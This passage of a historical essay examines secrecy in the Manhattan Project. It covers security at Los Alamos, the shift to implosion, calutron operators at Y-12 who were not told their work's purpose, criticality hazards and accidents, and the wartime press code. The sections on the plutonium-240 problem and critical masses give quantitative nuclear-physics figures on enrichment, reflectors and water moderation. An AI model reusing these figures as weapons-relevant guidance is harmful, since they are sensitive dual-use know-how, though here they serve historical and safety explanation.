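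The laboratory had to hide its purpose and even its existence from experts outside the Manhattan District. To get reports on guns, explosives or armor plate, its ordnance engineers used blind addresses and a Denver telephone number, and Tolman's office in Washington obtained documents for them.

### Living behind the fence

The isolation began before people reached the site. Nicholas Metropolis, a young physicist, arrived in Santa Fe with cryptic instructions to find room 9 in an office building. No door had that number, so he worked out which unmarked door it must be from the numbers on the others. Someone behind it asked whether anyone was expecting him.

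According to the Department of Energy, the laboratories stood in the Technical Area, behind a woven-wire fence nine and a half feet high with barbed wire on top, an automatic alarm and 159 floodlights. A second fence surrounded the whole town. Everyone carried a pass and wore a badge. Each outlying test area had its own list of names and badge numbers, and only people on the list could enter.

Residents could not travel beyond a limited local area, or meet acquaintances from outside, except on laboratory business or in a personal emergency. Nobody was happy with the definition of an emergency, although a small group thought the rules too lenient. The laboratory relaxed these restrictions in the fall of 1944. Army intelligence men watched the nearby towns. In July 1943 Groves asked Oppenheimer not to fly, not to drive more than a few miles, and to take a guard when driving around town, particularly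 after dark.

Mail censorship began in December 1943, partly because residents asked for it. A rumor had spread that someone was secretly opening letters, and people produced envelopes as evidence. Oppenheimer protested to Groves, whose investigators found nothing. Many members of the laboratory then urged the introduction of official censorship, presumably because they preferred censorship they knew about. Security officers also reviewed telegrams and listened to some long-distance telephone calls.

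Scientists at least got something in return for these restrictions. Most civilians lived on the site with their families, and those who were staff members could attend the colloquium. Enlisted men made up a growing share of the laboratory, but most could not attend. Those who were married could not bring their wives to Los Alamos or even to Santa Fe, and until August 1944 they could not visit them on leave.

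### The turn to implosion

Supporters of open discussion said it kept up morale and helped solve technical problems. The largest technical crisis at Los Alamos came in the summer of 1944, when scientists discovered that they could not use plutonium in a gun-type bomb.

In a reactor, some plutonium-239 nuclei capture an extra neutron and become plutonium-240, a kilogram of which undergoes nearly half a million spontaneous fissions per second. Reed calculates that six kilograms of plutonium containing just 1 percent of this isotope would emit about 70,000 neutrons a second. A gun takes about 100 millionths of a second to bring the two pieces together. About seven neutrons would appear in that time, and any of them could make the bomb fizzle. If assembly took only three millionths of a second, the average would fall to about 0.2 neutrons, and implosion was the only practical way to assemble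 the plutonium that fast.

The laboratory learned this through an ordinary assignment. Emilio Segrè's group had been measuring spontaneous fission since spring 1943, and in summer 1944 it measured plutonium from the reactor at Oak Ridge. Glenn Seaborg, the chemist who discovered plutonium, had foreseen the possibility at about the time of Serber's lectures, but no one could test it until reactor-made samples arrived, and more discussion would not have produced them sooner.

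Implosion came out of open discussion. Seth Neddermeyer, a physicist from the National Bureau of Standards, proposed it at the April 1943 conference, and on 4 July he and a small group set off TNT around hollow steel cylinders in an arroyo near the laboratory. That summer people were already talking about compressing the plutonium, firing the explosive electrically and shaping it into lenses that would focus the shock wave. All of these ideas went into the eventual bomb, but the laboratory took about a year to put even some of them into practice. It lacked explosives experts and ways to measure what happened in a test, and most of its effort went to the gun. Open discussion had brought implosion to the right people fifteen months early, but they did not give it enough support.

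Some useful knowledge spread between groups. Los Alamos had plenty of nuclear physicists but few people who understood how fluids and shock waves behave. Von Neumann and Geoffrey Taylor, a British consultant, supplied much of that understanding in discussions with the staff. Taylor pointed out that when a light material pushes a heavy one, the boundary between them is unstable. This principle affected the design of both the implosion bomb and the device that supplied its first neutrons, as well as predictions of the explosion. Different groups worked on these problems, and a rule confining each group to its own work might have kept Taylor's idea within the group that first consulted him.

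Other results passed between groups but hardly required open discussion. In February 1944 theorists calculated that the bomb might do the most damage if it exploded as high as 3,000 feet. Robert Brode's fuse group had been adapting a radio device that worked only at a few hundred feet, so it switched to other equipment and eventually chose a radar set designed to warn pilots of aircraft behind them. Segrè's measurements allowed the chemists to stop trying to purify plutonium to an extreme standard that only the gun had required. A division leader could have given Brode the new height and the chemists the new impurity limit they needed without explaining the reasons.

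In August 1944 Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around implosion. He created G Division, under Bacher, to study the physics of the weapon, and X Division, under the chemist George Kistiakowsky, to develop the explosives. The two divisions worked on parts of the same problem, sharing equipment and sometimes people. The Theoretical Division assigned its groups to particular experimental groups, and the theorists attended those groups' meetings. From March 1945 a committee of senior staff, called Cowpuncher because its job was to "ride herd on" the program, met often and issued a progress report twice a month. Most of the exchange of information that turned implosion into a weapon seems to have taken place through these working arrangements, with little help from the colloquium. The District's ordinary rules would still have made such arrangements very hard to run.

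The physicist Philip Morrison estimated that strict compartmentalization would have added six months to the laboratory's work, because people would have had to keep passing blueprints back and forth. The figure, which Thorpe quotes, is one veteran's guess, but Morrison's reasoning is convincing for the groups designing the implosion bomb, whose specifications kept changing as they learned from each other.

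The case for open discussion is less convincing for the people who made the parts. McAllister Hull, an enlisted man who directed the casting of the explosive lenses, could not attend the colloquium and had instructions to work on a need-to-know basis. Friends in the Theoretical Division told him a good deal unofficially, but he said he had not needed the theory to cast the lenses. Weisskopf's belief that each person had to "know the whole thing if he was to be creative" may have been true of the designers, but the bomb also depended on hundreds of people like Hull, who made what the designers had drawn.

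## Workers at Oak Ridge and Hanford who were not told the purpose

At Oak Ridge and Hanford, tens of thousands of people ran machines, handled chemicals and poured concrete without knowing what the plants made. They could do this because engineers had turned the science into instructions, such as keeping a needle on a red line. Because managers could not explain why the work mattered, they found it harder to persuade people to stay and keep quiet.

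### Finding and keeping the workers

The project's construction force peaked at about 90,000 in April 1944, and its operating and research staff reached nearly 69,000 in May 1945, according to the personnel volume of the Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History*. Oak Ridge and Hanford accounted for most of both. Y-12 alone employed 22,400 people by the spring of 1945, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview* (2005). Wilcox was a chemist at Y-12 and later Oak Ridge's official historian. In the museum's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview* (2006), he drew on a memoir by Tennessee Eastman's president to describe how Groves recruited the company on Christmas Eve 1942. Groves guessed that the plant would need about 2,000 people but would not tell the company where it would be or how it would work.

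The figures that Wellerstein took from the personnel volume show how quickly workers came and went.

| Workforce | Average monthly turnover | Resignations per dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Hanford construction | 20% | 3 |
| Oak Ridge construction | 17% | 2 |
| Oak Ridge operations | 6.6% | 1.3 |

By the end of 1946 the project had made about 610,000 hires, nearly five for every job at its peak. Even at the lower turnover rate for operations, a plant the size of Y-12 would have lost almost 1,500 people a month.

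The personnel volume lists secrecy among the causes of high turnover, along with the isolation of the sites, poor housing and crowded transport, because secrecy kept managers from running the usual campaigns telling people how much their jobs contributed to the war. Secrecy was probably a minor cause. Among workers who resigned from construction at Hanford, 26 percent gave illness as the reason, 19 percent were moving away and 14 percent had found another job. The rest cited family illness, working or living conditions, military service or wages. These reasons total 100 percent and do not include boredom or not knowing what the work was for, although the interviewers may have had no heading for such complaints.

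Pay seems to have mattered more to workers than explanations. In August 1943 DuPont cut the working week at Hanford from 58 hours to 48, against Groves's advice, and turnover among electricians and steamfitters rose sharply. The next month Groves ordered a 54-hour week. The extra overtime pay reduced turnover and brought in more recruits. The District also had a way to discourage quitting, since an employer could refuse a departing worker a "certificate of availability," without which he in theory could not take another job for sixty days.

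Workers had many reasons to leave Hanford. Robert Bubenzer, a supervisor there, remembered heavy drinking, homesickness and nervous breakdowns in a 1986 interview that Cindy Kelly quotes in a comment on Wellerstein's article. Barbed wire surrounded the camp, which housed men and women separately, sometimes even husbands and wives. Bubenzer said it was "almost like being in prison."

### One control panel at Y-12

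Y-12 had 1,152 calutrons, the machines that separated uranium isotopes with a magnet. Each one needed someone at a control panel around the clock. Tennessee Eastman gave the job to young women, many of them just out of high school. According to the Tennessee Encyclopedia, the company chose them partly because men were scarce and partly because people at the time considered sitting and watching dials suitable work for women.

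Ruth Huddleston was not told the purpose of her work. According to Blue Ridge Country's *Girl Power, Circa 1940*, she trained for a week, and her instructors told her that all she needed to know was that she was helping to end the war. She then worked eight-hour shifts at a panel connected to a machine in the next room.

Inside the machine, a heater turned a uranium compound into vapor. A stream of electrons gave the vapor an electric charge, and a high voltage drove it upward through the magnetic field, which bent it into a half circle. At the top, the lighter and heavier isotopes arrived about a quarter of an inch apart and passed through slits into separate pockets. If the heat, the voltages or the electron current drifted, the beam spread or missed its pocket, and the uranium ended up on the walls.

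The panel meters measured these voltages and currents in kilovolts, milliamps and microamps. A physicist would have wanted to know the safe range for each reading and how it depended on the others. Tennessee Eastman's staff instead marked a red line on each meter in grease pencil. Wilcox said the instruction was simply to turn Knob A until the needle on Meter A reached the line, then do the same with the next knob.

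The operators also learned a private vocabulary. According to the history blog Amusing Planet's *The Calutron Girls Who Helped Built The Atomic Bomb* (2022), they learned to raise the "M voltage" and the "G voltage" so that "Product" reached a "birdcage" inside the "E box," which gave them the right "Q" and "R." The E box, at the top of the machine, was presumably the collector, and Q and R the two streams of uranium, but an operator could follow these instructions without knowing that. If a needle moved too far and she could not bring it back, she had to call someone.

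Her supervisors could judge the result by how long the beam stayed on target. Bob Ellingson, who was responsible for the technical operation of one group of calutrons, called this time "inage," according to the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Bob Ellingson remembers*. It meant the hours when the current was high enough to show that the beam was hitting "in" the pocket. After several days the run ended, and other workers took the machine apart, cleaned out the uranium and reloaded the machine. The operator had learned to tell a good run from a bad one, but she had not learned what the machine was collecting or why anyone wanted it.

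Officials gave some employees at the plant a false account of the process and warned them that they were hearing it only to help them do their jobs. The National Counterintelligence Center's history does not record what this account was. The women whose recollections survive remembered being told nothing, so officials may have given the cover story mainly to people whose work required some idea of what was happening inside the machine.

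### The race between operators and physicists

The best-known story about the women who ran the calutrons is that they outperformed the scientists. In Wilcox's version, Lawrence worried that he could never find enough physicists with doctorates for all the machines. Tennessee Eastman proposed using high school graduates and red lines, but the physicists objected. To settle the dispute, each side ran five calutrons for a week, and the young women "won hands down." The company then hired more of them.

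The Wikipedia article *Y-12 National Security Complex* gives a different account, in which the women were already producing more than Lawrence's scientists when he agreed to a race, and his defeat raised the morale of the company's workers. This version probably comes from a memoir by Kenneth Nichols, the district engineer.

Some kind of contest probably took place, but the details are doubtful. Wilcox gave no source, and he must have heard the story from someone else, because he said in his 2005 interview that as a chemist he had known "nothing at all about the calutrons." The two versions differ on whether the race came before or after the company hired the women, and neither gives production figures. Tennessee Eastman would have needed the women anyway. Experienced people from Berkeley ran the first calutrons, but the plant soon had more than they could operate, according to the Y-12 National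 Security Complex's *Both construction and operations continue to increase*.

The National Park Service attributes the women's success to their ignorance of the process. They reported problems to a supervisor, whereas a scientist would have tried to fix them, and they did not overthink small adjustments. This seems a fair description of the work, and it supports Groves's belief that people were more efficient when they kept to their own tasks. But the physicists may have lost because they kept experimenting with machines that needed steady operation. A woman who knew that the needle measured a beam of uranium could still have kept it on the red line. The method also depended on people who understood the machine well enough to draw the line in the right place and to help when an operator reported a problem.

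The plant's first operators made "frequent and costly mistakes" in the autumn of 1943, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Oak Ridge, TN*, though the worst failures that season were in the equipment.

### How the project kept people quiet

On the last day of Gladys Owens's training as an operator, a man in a suit came into the classroom and said he could teach the class how to do the work but could not tell them what it was. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex, he added that "if our enemy gets it first, God help us!" Owens told the story about sixty years later, and the printed versions differ slightly, but it shows how managers could make a secret seem important without revealing any of it.

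Signs around the sites repeated the message, including a billboard that ended, "when you leave here, let it stay here!" The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History traces the campaign against "loose talk" to Groves's fear that an enemy network might piece together the project from stray phrases and place names. If that was the danger, even a trivial remark could matter, and workers could not judge for themselves what was safe to say. The security staff wanted people to become "instinctively alert-minded and security-wise," in a phrase the National Counterintelligence Center quotes.

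The District used similar methods to keep people working. According to the personnel volume, the District ran contests for good attendance, which it called "presenteeism," and appealed to patriotism through company newspapers, billboards and movie trailers. Wilcox remembered the Army using war news to remind people how badly the country needed their work, and stressing this more in 1945.

Chemists heard much blunter threats. Wilcox was twenty when he reported to Eastman Kodak in Rochester, New York, for training in May 1943. A vice president, James McNally, told him and another recruit that they would be working with uranium but must not say the word again until after the war. They were to call it "Tuballoy," with the chemical symbol T. If anyone heard them say "uranium," they would lose their jobs and might go to jail. Wilcox remembered gripping his chair until his knuckles turned white.

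The Federation of American Scientists found that, in practice, the District usually only reprimanded workers who talked. According to Wellerstein's figures, managers at Hanford dismissed construction workers for poor work or chronic absence, so they must have fired very few for talking or recorded those cases under another heading. But workers did not have these figures, and the District had undercover agents in the plants, so a worker could not be sure who was listening.

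Secrecy also weakened the workers' position when they had a complaint. The National Labor Relations Board normally held public hearings on union disputes, but the District would not allow them because they might reveal secret information. It set up its own grievance procedure instead. At Oak Ridge, District representatives attended union meetings and, with the unions' permission, read some of their correspondence. The District did not open the Oak Ridge plants to union organizing until the spring of 1946.

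### From laborer to chemist

Laborers and townspeople knew what they could see. Buildings had numbers instead of names, and buses went to "Y-12" or "K-25." About 3,000 freight cars arrived full and left empty each week by one of Wilcox's accounts, and each month by the other. He told a story that the railroad's managers asked Nichols to remember them when he finally had something to ship. The plant's product left in two containers the size of coffee cups, inside a briefcase chained to the wrist of an officer in plain clothes.

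Technical men such as Ellingson knew more than the women who monitored the dials. By July 1945 he could tell that something special was about to happen, because his instructions were to collect as much of the product as possible.

Unlike most people at the plant, Wilcox knew the material was uranium. He and the other recruits spent the summer of 1943 working out its chemistry in locked rooms, with almost nothing in print to guide them. At Y-12 he purified what came out of the calutrons, but he had no idea what went on inside the "big red buildings" that housed them.

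One night in late February 1944, Wilcox's boss gave him about 200 grams of uranium to purify and stressed that he must not lose any of it, contaminate it or waste time. Wilcox thought his boss had also suggested staying with it overnight. Instead, Wilcox left it to dry in an oven, in a glass funnel inside a steel can, and went on a date. As the can cooled, it shrank and crushed the funnel. The chemists recovered all the uranium but lost a day or two purifying it again, and Wilcox nearly lost his job.

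He realized only later that this was probably the first real batch of enriched uranium from the plant, and the museum's history of Oak Ridge does record an output of about 200 grams by the end of that month. If he had known that Los Alamos was desperate for samples, he might have canceled the date. But he already knew the batch was important and had dried uranium this way many times, so his mistake was at least partly due to overconfidence.

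A year later the chemists had orders to save every milligram. To recover the uranium, they burned lab coats and the diapers they used as wiping cloths. They also siphoned off the water that cooled the roof of the chemistry building and boiled it down. Wilcox had seen the urgency for himself, but he did not learn until around 2000 that the project's leaders had said in January 1945 that they expected to have enough material by August.

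One man who spent much of his life studying Oak Ridge estimated that about 73,000 of its 75,000 people had no idea what the place was for. His figure is a guess, and it covers the town's whole population, including children, so it does not show what share of the workers knew.

### What they learned about the dangers

Supervisors could give operators safety rules, but they could not explain the hazards behind them without revealing that the material was uranium. This problem became much more serious when enough enriched uranium accumulated to risk an accidental chain reaction.

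Even chemists who knew the material may have heard little about its health effects. In his interviews, Wilcox describes McNally's threats about the word "uranium" at length but mentions no health warning. He may have received one and forgotten it, or thought it not worth mentioning sixty years later. In 2006 he called the product's radioactivity "entirely harmless" because it consisted of alpha particles. These cannot penetrate the skin, so he was right about uranium in a closed container. But inhaled or swallowed uranium can damage the kidneys and irradiate the lungs, and his colleagues were burning contaminated cloth.

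The planners put the plants and the town in separate valleys so that an accident at a plant would not destroy the town as well. According to Wilcox, Groves decided that Oak Ridge was too close to Knoxville for the large plutonium reactors because traces of radioactivity would reach the city and give away the secret. The residents did not know what the plants did, so they could not have weighed these risks when they decided to live there.

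Most of the workforce faced more danger from ordinary building-site hazards than from radiation. In a comment on his article, Wellerstein writes that construction workers usually ran the highest risks, which came from accidents with machinery such as cement trucks. A worker in the process buildings who left before August 1945 without knowing what he had handled could not have told a doctor about it.

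### 6 August 1945

Huddleston was at work when someone announced that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima, and the operators learned that they had helped make its fuel. Wilcox remembered surprise and then relief: "So this is the vital war work we have been doing." A week later the Knoxville paper printed the word "Peace" in letters eight inches high, and the relief turned to joy. Wilcox said nobody he knew gloried in the deaths at Hiroshima, which he compared with those in the firebombing of Tokyo. He believed the two atomic bombs had ended the war, was proud of his part in that, and thought compartmentalization "really did work."

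Y-12 shut down its larger calutrons in September 1945 and began laying off 10,000 people. By the end of 1946 it had let about 20,000 go. Wilcox, one of the 2,000 or so who stayed, called the period traumatic.

In these recollections, workers express pride much more often than resentment at having been kept ignorant. They complained about mud, housing, loneliness and the fences, and Wilcox expressed no anger about the secrecy. But he spent his career at the Oak Ridge plants, lived in the town for more than sixty years and campaigned to preserve its history. Someone who quit Hanford after a month, or lost a job at Y-12 and moved away, was less likely to give a museum an interview.

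The workers had a serious ground for complaint, whether or not many of them felt it. Scientists in Chicago knew enough about the bomb to sign a petition against using it on Japan without warning, but a Y-12 operator who would have objected to making such a weapon didn't learn she had helped make one until after it was used.

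## The risk of an accidental chain reaction at Oak Ridge

The people who ran the Oak Ridge plants without knowing their purpose faced a danger that no earlier chemical plant had posed. If enough enriched uranium collects in one place, a chain reaction can start by accident. In a tank or drum, the uranium usually boils or spreads out before it can explode like a weapon, but the burst of radiation can kill people nearby. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) describes 22 accidental chain reactions in processing plants between 1953 and 1999, which killed nine people and damaged no equipment.

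### Why no single quantity is safe

The critical mass depends on anything that changes how many neutrons escape from the uranium or how easily the rest cause fission.

Uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and dilutes the uranium-235, so the critical mass falls as enrichment rises. *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues, 2021) gives the critical mass of a metal sphere as roughly proportional to 1/(ρ²C^1.7), where ρ is the density and C is the share of uranium-235. A bare sphere of pure uranium-235 needs about 46 kilograms. At 80 percent enrichment, the level in the Hiroshima bomb, the formula gives about 68 kilograms. In the 1950s Los Alamos built a critical bare sphere of 94 percent enriched uranium that weighed 52 kilograms, so 50 kilograms is a fair round figure for highly enriched metal.

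Uranium that would go critical as a sphere may be safe in a narrow pipe, because so many neutrons escape through the sides. A worker who empties several pipes into one wide drum can cause a chain reaction without adding any uranium. At Y-12 in June 1958, uranium solution leaked into a vessel that workers had cleaned, drained with the wash water into a 55-gallon drum, and went critical. Eight people received significant or severe doses of radiation.

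Material around the uranium can reflect neutrons back into it, like the tamper in a bomb. A thick shell of natural uranium cuts the critical mass of a metal sphere to about 16 kilograms. Water, concrete and people also reflect neutrons. *Nuclear Criticality Safety* (Schlesser, 1992) reproduces measurements on a storage vault for bomb parts, and four people standing in the corridor seem to have shifted one of the readings. Neutrons from one container can also enter the next, so containers that are safe when far apart may be dangerous in a stack.

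Water has the largest effect. The hydrogen nuclei in water weigh about the same as a neutron, so a collision with one can take away much of a neutron's speed, as when one billiard ball hits another. A slow neutron is hundreds of times more likely than a fast one to split a uranium-235 nucleus it meets. At the most dangerous concentration, with more water around the container, less than 1 kilogram of dissolved uranium-235 can go critical, roughly a fiftieth of the amount required for a bare metal sphere.

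Suppose a plant manager knew only the critical mass of uranium metal and cautiously limited each room to 5 kilograms, a tenth of that mass. That much metal on a bench would be safe, but dissolved in a large round tank, it could be more than five times the critical amount for a solution. The manager might also let workers stack boxes of uranium on both sides of a wall, because each room was within its limit.

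Even the physicists at Los Alamos had an accident with water. On 6 June 1945 they put 35.4 kilograms of enriched uranium metal in a plastic box inside a tank and began filling it with water. The box leaked, and a chain reaction started before the tank was full. It stopped when the water level fell and the water inside the box boiled. Some people received radiation doses, but none was lethal.

### Segrè and Feynman at Oak Ridge

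Decades later, in *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman described how the project discovered this danger at Oak Ridge. He did not name the plant, but he mentioned evaporators, uranium nitrate and repeated purification, which suggest the chemistry buildings at Y-12. By his account, senior people there knew they were separating uranium but not how a bomb worked, and those below them did not know even that much.

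Army officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, which Feynman remembered as "20 kilograms or whatever it was." They reasoned that the plant would never hold that much purified uranium, so there was no danger. Nobody had told them that much less uranium could start a chain reaction when it was dissolved in water. Feynman said a solution needed only a hundredth as much. The true figure is nearer a twentieth of his 20 kilograms, which was still small enough to make the officers' reasoning unsafe.

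Emilio Segrè discovered the risk of an accidental chain reaction while visiting Oak Ridge for another reason. The plant's chemists were having trouble measuring how much uranium-235 their samples contained, and written instructions from Los Alamos had not helped, so Segrè wanted to watch them work. The Army refused at first because its policy was to keep all of Los Alamos's information in one place, but he insisted.

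As Emilio Segrè walked through the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large container of green liquid, a solution of uranium nitrate. He asked whether they would handle it the same way once they had purified it, and they said yes. "Won't it explode?" he asked. Feynman recalled that the Army took the workers' alarm as proof that it should not have let any information into the plant.

Oppenheimer telegraphed Segrè to go through the entire plant and note where uranium would collect. Meanwhile, two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much uranium could safely be in one place. Robert Christy's group worked on solutions and Feynman's on dry powder in boxes. Christy was supposed to take the results to Oak Ridge, but he caught pneumonia and Feynman went instead.

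Feynman toured the plant and decided the situation was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed large lots of boxes in one room but missed others on the far side of the wall. Feynman recommended adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and moving the boxes farther apart.

Before Feynman left Los Alamos, Oppenheimer gave him a list of technically able people who had to attend the safety meeting. If they were absent, Feynman was to say that Los Alamos "cannot accept the responsibility for the safety of the Oak Ridge plant." They attended, but Feynman's escort, a Lieutenant Zumwalt, told him that the colonel wanted him to explain only what to do, not how neutrons behaved. Feynman answered that people could not obey rules without understanding how they worked, and that Los Alamos would not take responsibility unless they were fully informed. The colonel went to the window,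 thought for five minutes and agreed.

Feynman then told the meeting about slow neutrons, cadmium and the need to keep material apart. This was elementary at Los Alamos, but he said his audience had never heard any of it. The plant set up small groups to do their own calculations, and engineers started to redesign the equipment.

When Feynman returned a few months later, two engineers showed him blueprints for a new building to handle the separated uranium. They already understood the hazard and had tried to make sure that no single stuck valve could let too much material accumulate. Feynman could not read the drawings, so he pointed to a symbol that might have been a valve or a window and asked what would happen if it stuck. By luck, he had found a flaw in the design, and after tracing the pipes back and forth, the engineers told him he was "absolutely right."

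### What the official history adds

The conversations with the colonel and Oppenheimer, the five minutes at the window and the lucky question about the valve come from Feynman's recollection. He gave no date for either visit, admitted that his memory was very bad and told the story to amuse his audience. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says that he helped Oak Ridge engineers with safe storage, but its short profile may be based on his stories.

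The volume on K-25 in the Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History* shows that criticality influenced the plant's design. Kellex, the company that designed K-25, had limits on how much uranium could collect in its equipment. Most of these limits came from Edward Teller and his colleagues at Los Alamos. Teller relied on theory and on experiments under conditions that only partly matched those in the plant, so he included safety margins that the history calls large but rather uncertain.

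Feynman said no information passed between the sites, which was wrong about K-25 but may have been nearly true of Y-12's chemists. The official history supports his broader point that the plants depended on Los Alamos to tell them what was safe. In December 1946 the superintendent of K-25 proposed asking Feynman, Oppenheimer and Fermi to advise on these hazards.

K-25's record counts somewhat against Feynman's view that rules are useless without an explanation. The plant operated under Teller's limits throughout the war and had no criticality accident, although the history mentions no general teaching about critical mass for its supervisors until the summer of 1946. The limits may have worked because engineers had built them into the equipment, so they did not depend on each operator's judgment. K-25 also enriched its uranium only partway during the war, which made an accident less likely.

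The rules became more thorough in 1946, when the District wanted K-25 to produce uranium enriched to about 95 percent. A Department of Energy supplement to the same history describes the safety review. The reviewers approved the plan on condition that the operating company did the following:

- It had to keep physicists on its staff who understood critical mass.
- It had to account more precisely for the uranium entering and leaving the plant, so that it could detect any buildup.
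- It had to check the equipment periodically for deposits.

The reviewers disagreed about how far to trust the uranium accounts. P. C. Keith, the former head of Kellex, wanted the plant to stop before the missing uranium, plus the possible error in the figures, exceeded a critical mass. George Felbeck of Union Carbide objected that small errors would add up to more than a critical mass if the plant ran long enough, and he preferred to inspect the equipment. Inspectors had found only slight deposits by then, but Teller still warned of "a considerable chance" that a chain reaction would eventually occur by accident. The plant installed radiation monitors and gave its staff instructions for evacuation.

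### Secrecy and missing measurements

In a history that Schlesser reprinted, Hugh Paxton, who worked on critical experiments at Los Alamos for many years, blamed a lack of data. He wrote that engineers had to design the plants without guidance on criticality because experiments could not begin until enriched uranium and plutonium were available. His claim is too sweeping for K-25, which had Teller's calculated limits, but sharing information could not have supplied measurements that nobody had made.

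The best-informed people in the project were also unsure of the critical masses. In his lectures at Los Alamos, Serber had warned that his values were "still quite uncertain." Los Alamos did not begin to receive large pieces of enriched uranium until late 1944, and its wartime formula for critical mass had the wrong exponent for density, according to Hutchinson and colleagues. K-25 did not have its own experiments until late 1945, when physicists tested 40 kilograms of partly enriched uranium but could not properly reproduce conditions in the plant. One of the later series of experiments generally confirmed Teller's extrapolations.

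Y-12's staff mainly lacked a basic fact that physicists had known before the war: water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more easily. A physicist who knew this could have warned the plant that a tank of solution might go critical with far less uranium-235 than a bomb needed. Christy and Feynman were able to set limits without waiting for experiments on plant equipment.

Some people who knew about slow neutrons were already working at Oak Ridge. On the night of 3 November 1943, physicists there were loading uranium into the Graphite Reactor, an experimental pile. Snell and Weinberg (1964), in *History and accomplishments of the Oak Ridge graphite reactor*, recount that the two directors had left orders not to reach criticality until they arrived in the morning. The physicists had overestimated the critical mass, so Louis Slotin had to knock on the directors' doors at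 four in the morning. Even these experts got the critical mass wrong, but they knew what a moderator did. If Feynman's account of Y-12 is right, the rules had kept that knowledge from chemists on the same reservation.

Secrecy seems to have been the main reason that Y-12's staff did not recognize the hazard. It also made the discovery depend on chance, since Segrè was let into the plant only because the chemists had trouble with their measurements. Nobody could say exactly how large the hazard was, mainly because the necessary measurements were missing.

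The danger was probably not immediate when Feynman arrived. He said the plant had only tiny amounts of uranium-235 at the time, and Y-12 had made only about 200 grams by the end of February 1944, too little for a chain reaction even in water. The risk grew with output, though the plant kept its stock down by sending finished material to Los Alamos. Feynman's claim that the plant "would have blown up" without the warning is an exaggeration. A more realistic danger was a radiation accident that killed several workers, which could have halted production.

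### What knowledge could prevent

No criticality accident happened at Oak Ridge during the war. McLaughlin and colleagues date the first in any processing plant to March 1953, at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium works. It happened in much the way Feynman had feared. The rules there allowed no more than 500 grams of plutonium in a vessel and required certain vessels to stay empty. Nobody had trained the operators in criticality, and the staff were ignoring both rules. The log also listed one vessel as empty when it already held five liters of solution.

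Two operators added more solution to that vessel. The mixture foamed, gave off gas and became hot, but neither man realized that a chain reaction had occurred. They pumped the liquid back, finished their shift and told nobody. Two days later one of them became seriously ill. The log would still have been wrong, but an operator who knew why the limits existed might have obeyed them, and would have been much more likely to recognize the accident and leave.

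At Los Alamos, two men who understood critical mass very well died in criticality accidents. On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a 6.2-kilogram plutonium sphere when he dropped one onto the assembly. The bricks reflected neutrons, and the extra one made the plutonium supercritical. He quickly pushed it away but had already received a dose of radiation that killed him 28 days later.

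On 21 May 1946 Slotin, who had been advising Oak Ridge on its own criticality experiments, used the same sphere to show his colleague Alvin Graves how to assemble a nearly critical system. He was lowering a hollow beryllium hemisphere over the plutonium, with one edge resting on a screwdriver, when the screwdriver slipped. People in the room saw a blue flash. Slotin threw off the hemisphere, which stopped the reaction, but he died nine days later.

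These deaths do not show that the project would have been safer if Los Alamos had known less. Daghlian and Slotin deliberately worked close to criticality, by hand, while the plants were trying to stay far below it. Their knowledge allowed them to do the experiments, but it could not prevent accidents like Daghlian dropping a brick or Slotin's screwdriver slipping.

Raemer Schreiber, a physicist who was in the room with Slotin, wrote a report a week after the accident, which Malenfant (1996) reprinted in *Lessons Learned From Early Criticality Accidents*. Slotin had said he would do the demonstration "in about two minutes," and Schreiber had joked that in that case he would leave. Schreiber thought nearly everyone present shared the responsibility, because they knew enough to object but had not.

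Schreiber doubted that new rules would prevent more accidents, since Slotin had nominally followed the existing ones. He wanted observers with the power to stop an experiment, and he thought that anyone who stopped being nervous about the work should move to another job. He also recommended remote control wherever possible, provided the equipment could stop a reaction quickly. Los Alamos suspended assembly by hand and built a site where operators worked a quarter of a mile from the experiments. Accidental bursts of radiation still occurred there, but Paxton recalled that none did any harm.

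## Press censorship and the handling of Congress

Army officers could decide what a chemist at Y-12 learned, but they could not give orders to newspaper editors, whom the First Amendment protected, or to Congress, which controlled the project's funding. The project's leaders needed help from both and had to reveal part of the secret to get it.

### A code without penalties

Roosevelt set up the Office of Censorship in December 1941, less than two weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and put Byron Price, executive news editor of the Associated Press, in charge. The office had legal power to censor mail, cables and telephone calls that crossed the border, but it could only make requests of the domestic press. According to McDaniel's *The war on words* (1972), Price had to reach more than 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weekly or semiweekly papers and 925 radio stations. In January 1942 his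 staff issued printed codes listing subjects to avoid. They revised the codes several times and sent out confidential notes when a new subject came up between editions.

Editors agreed to leave out the listed subjects unless an "appropriate authority," usually a military or government official, released the news. Unsure editors could telephone the office or send in a story for review, but nobody in Washington read everything before publication. In its *Code of Wartime Practices for American Broadcasters* (1943), the office told station managers to use the booklet "to censor your own operations."

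The code carried no penalties of its own, as the historian Michael Sweeney explains in *Secrets of Victory* (2001). In April 1943 the managing editor of the *Los Angeles Times* was angry that his paper had no seat on the president's train, and one of his reporters telephoned the office to ask what would happen if the paper announced the trip in advance. Nathaniel Howard, a former Cleveland editor who headed the office's Press Division, replied that the office would "sock the *Times* with everything we had." The office could only denounce the paper, warn it about the Espionage Act and urge other papers not to follow its example, but the *Times* backed down.

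Price sometimes denounced papers publicly, as he did in June 1942 when the *Philadelphia Daily News* revealed a secret visit by the Soviet foreign minister. The government considered prosecuting only one violation of the code, a *Chicago Tribune* report on the battle of Midway. Editors had other reasons to comply, such as patriotism, fear of their competitors' anger and the likelihood that compulsory censorship would come next. The government also had harsher powers outside the code. According to EBSCO, officials used the Espionage Act and the Trading with the Enemy Act to suppress about thirty publications or restrict their mailing. A magazine that reached its subscribers by post could therefore lose access to them, even though the code was voluntary.

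Sweeney found that no print journalist and only one radio journalist deliberately broke the code after understanding it. Thousands of violations still occurred because people had not received the code, had not read it, or did not understand what it covered.

### Naming the forbidden subjects

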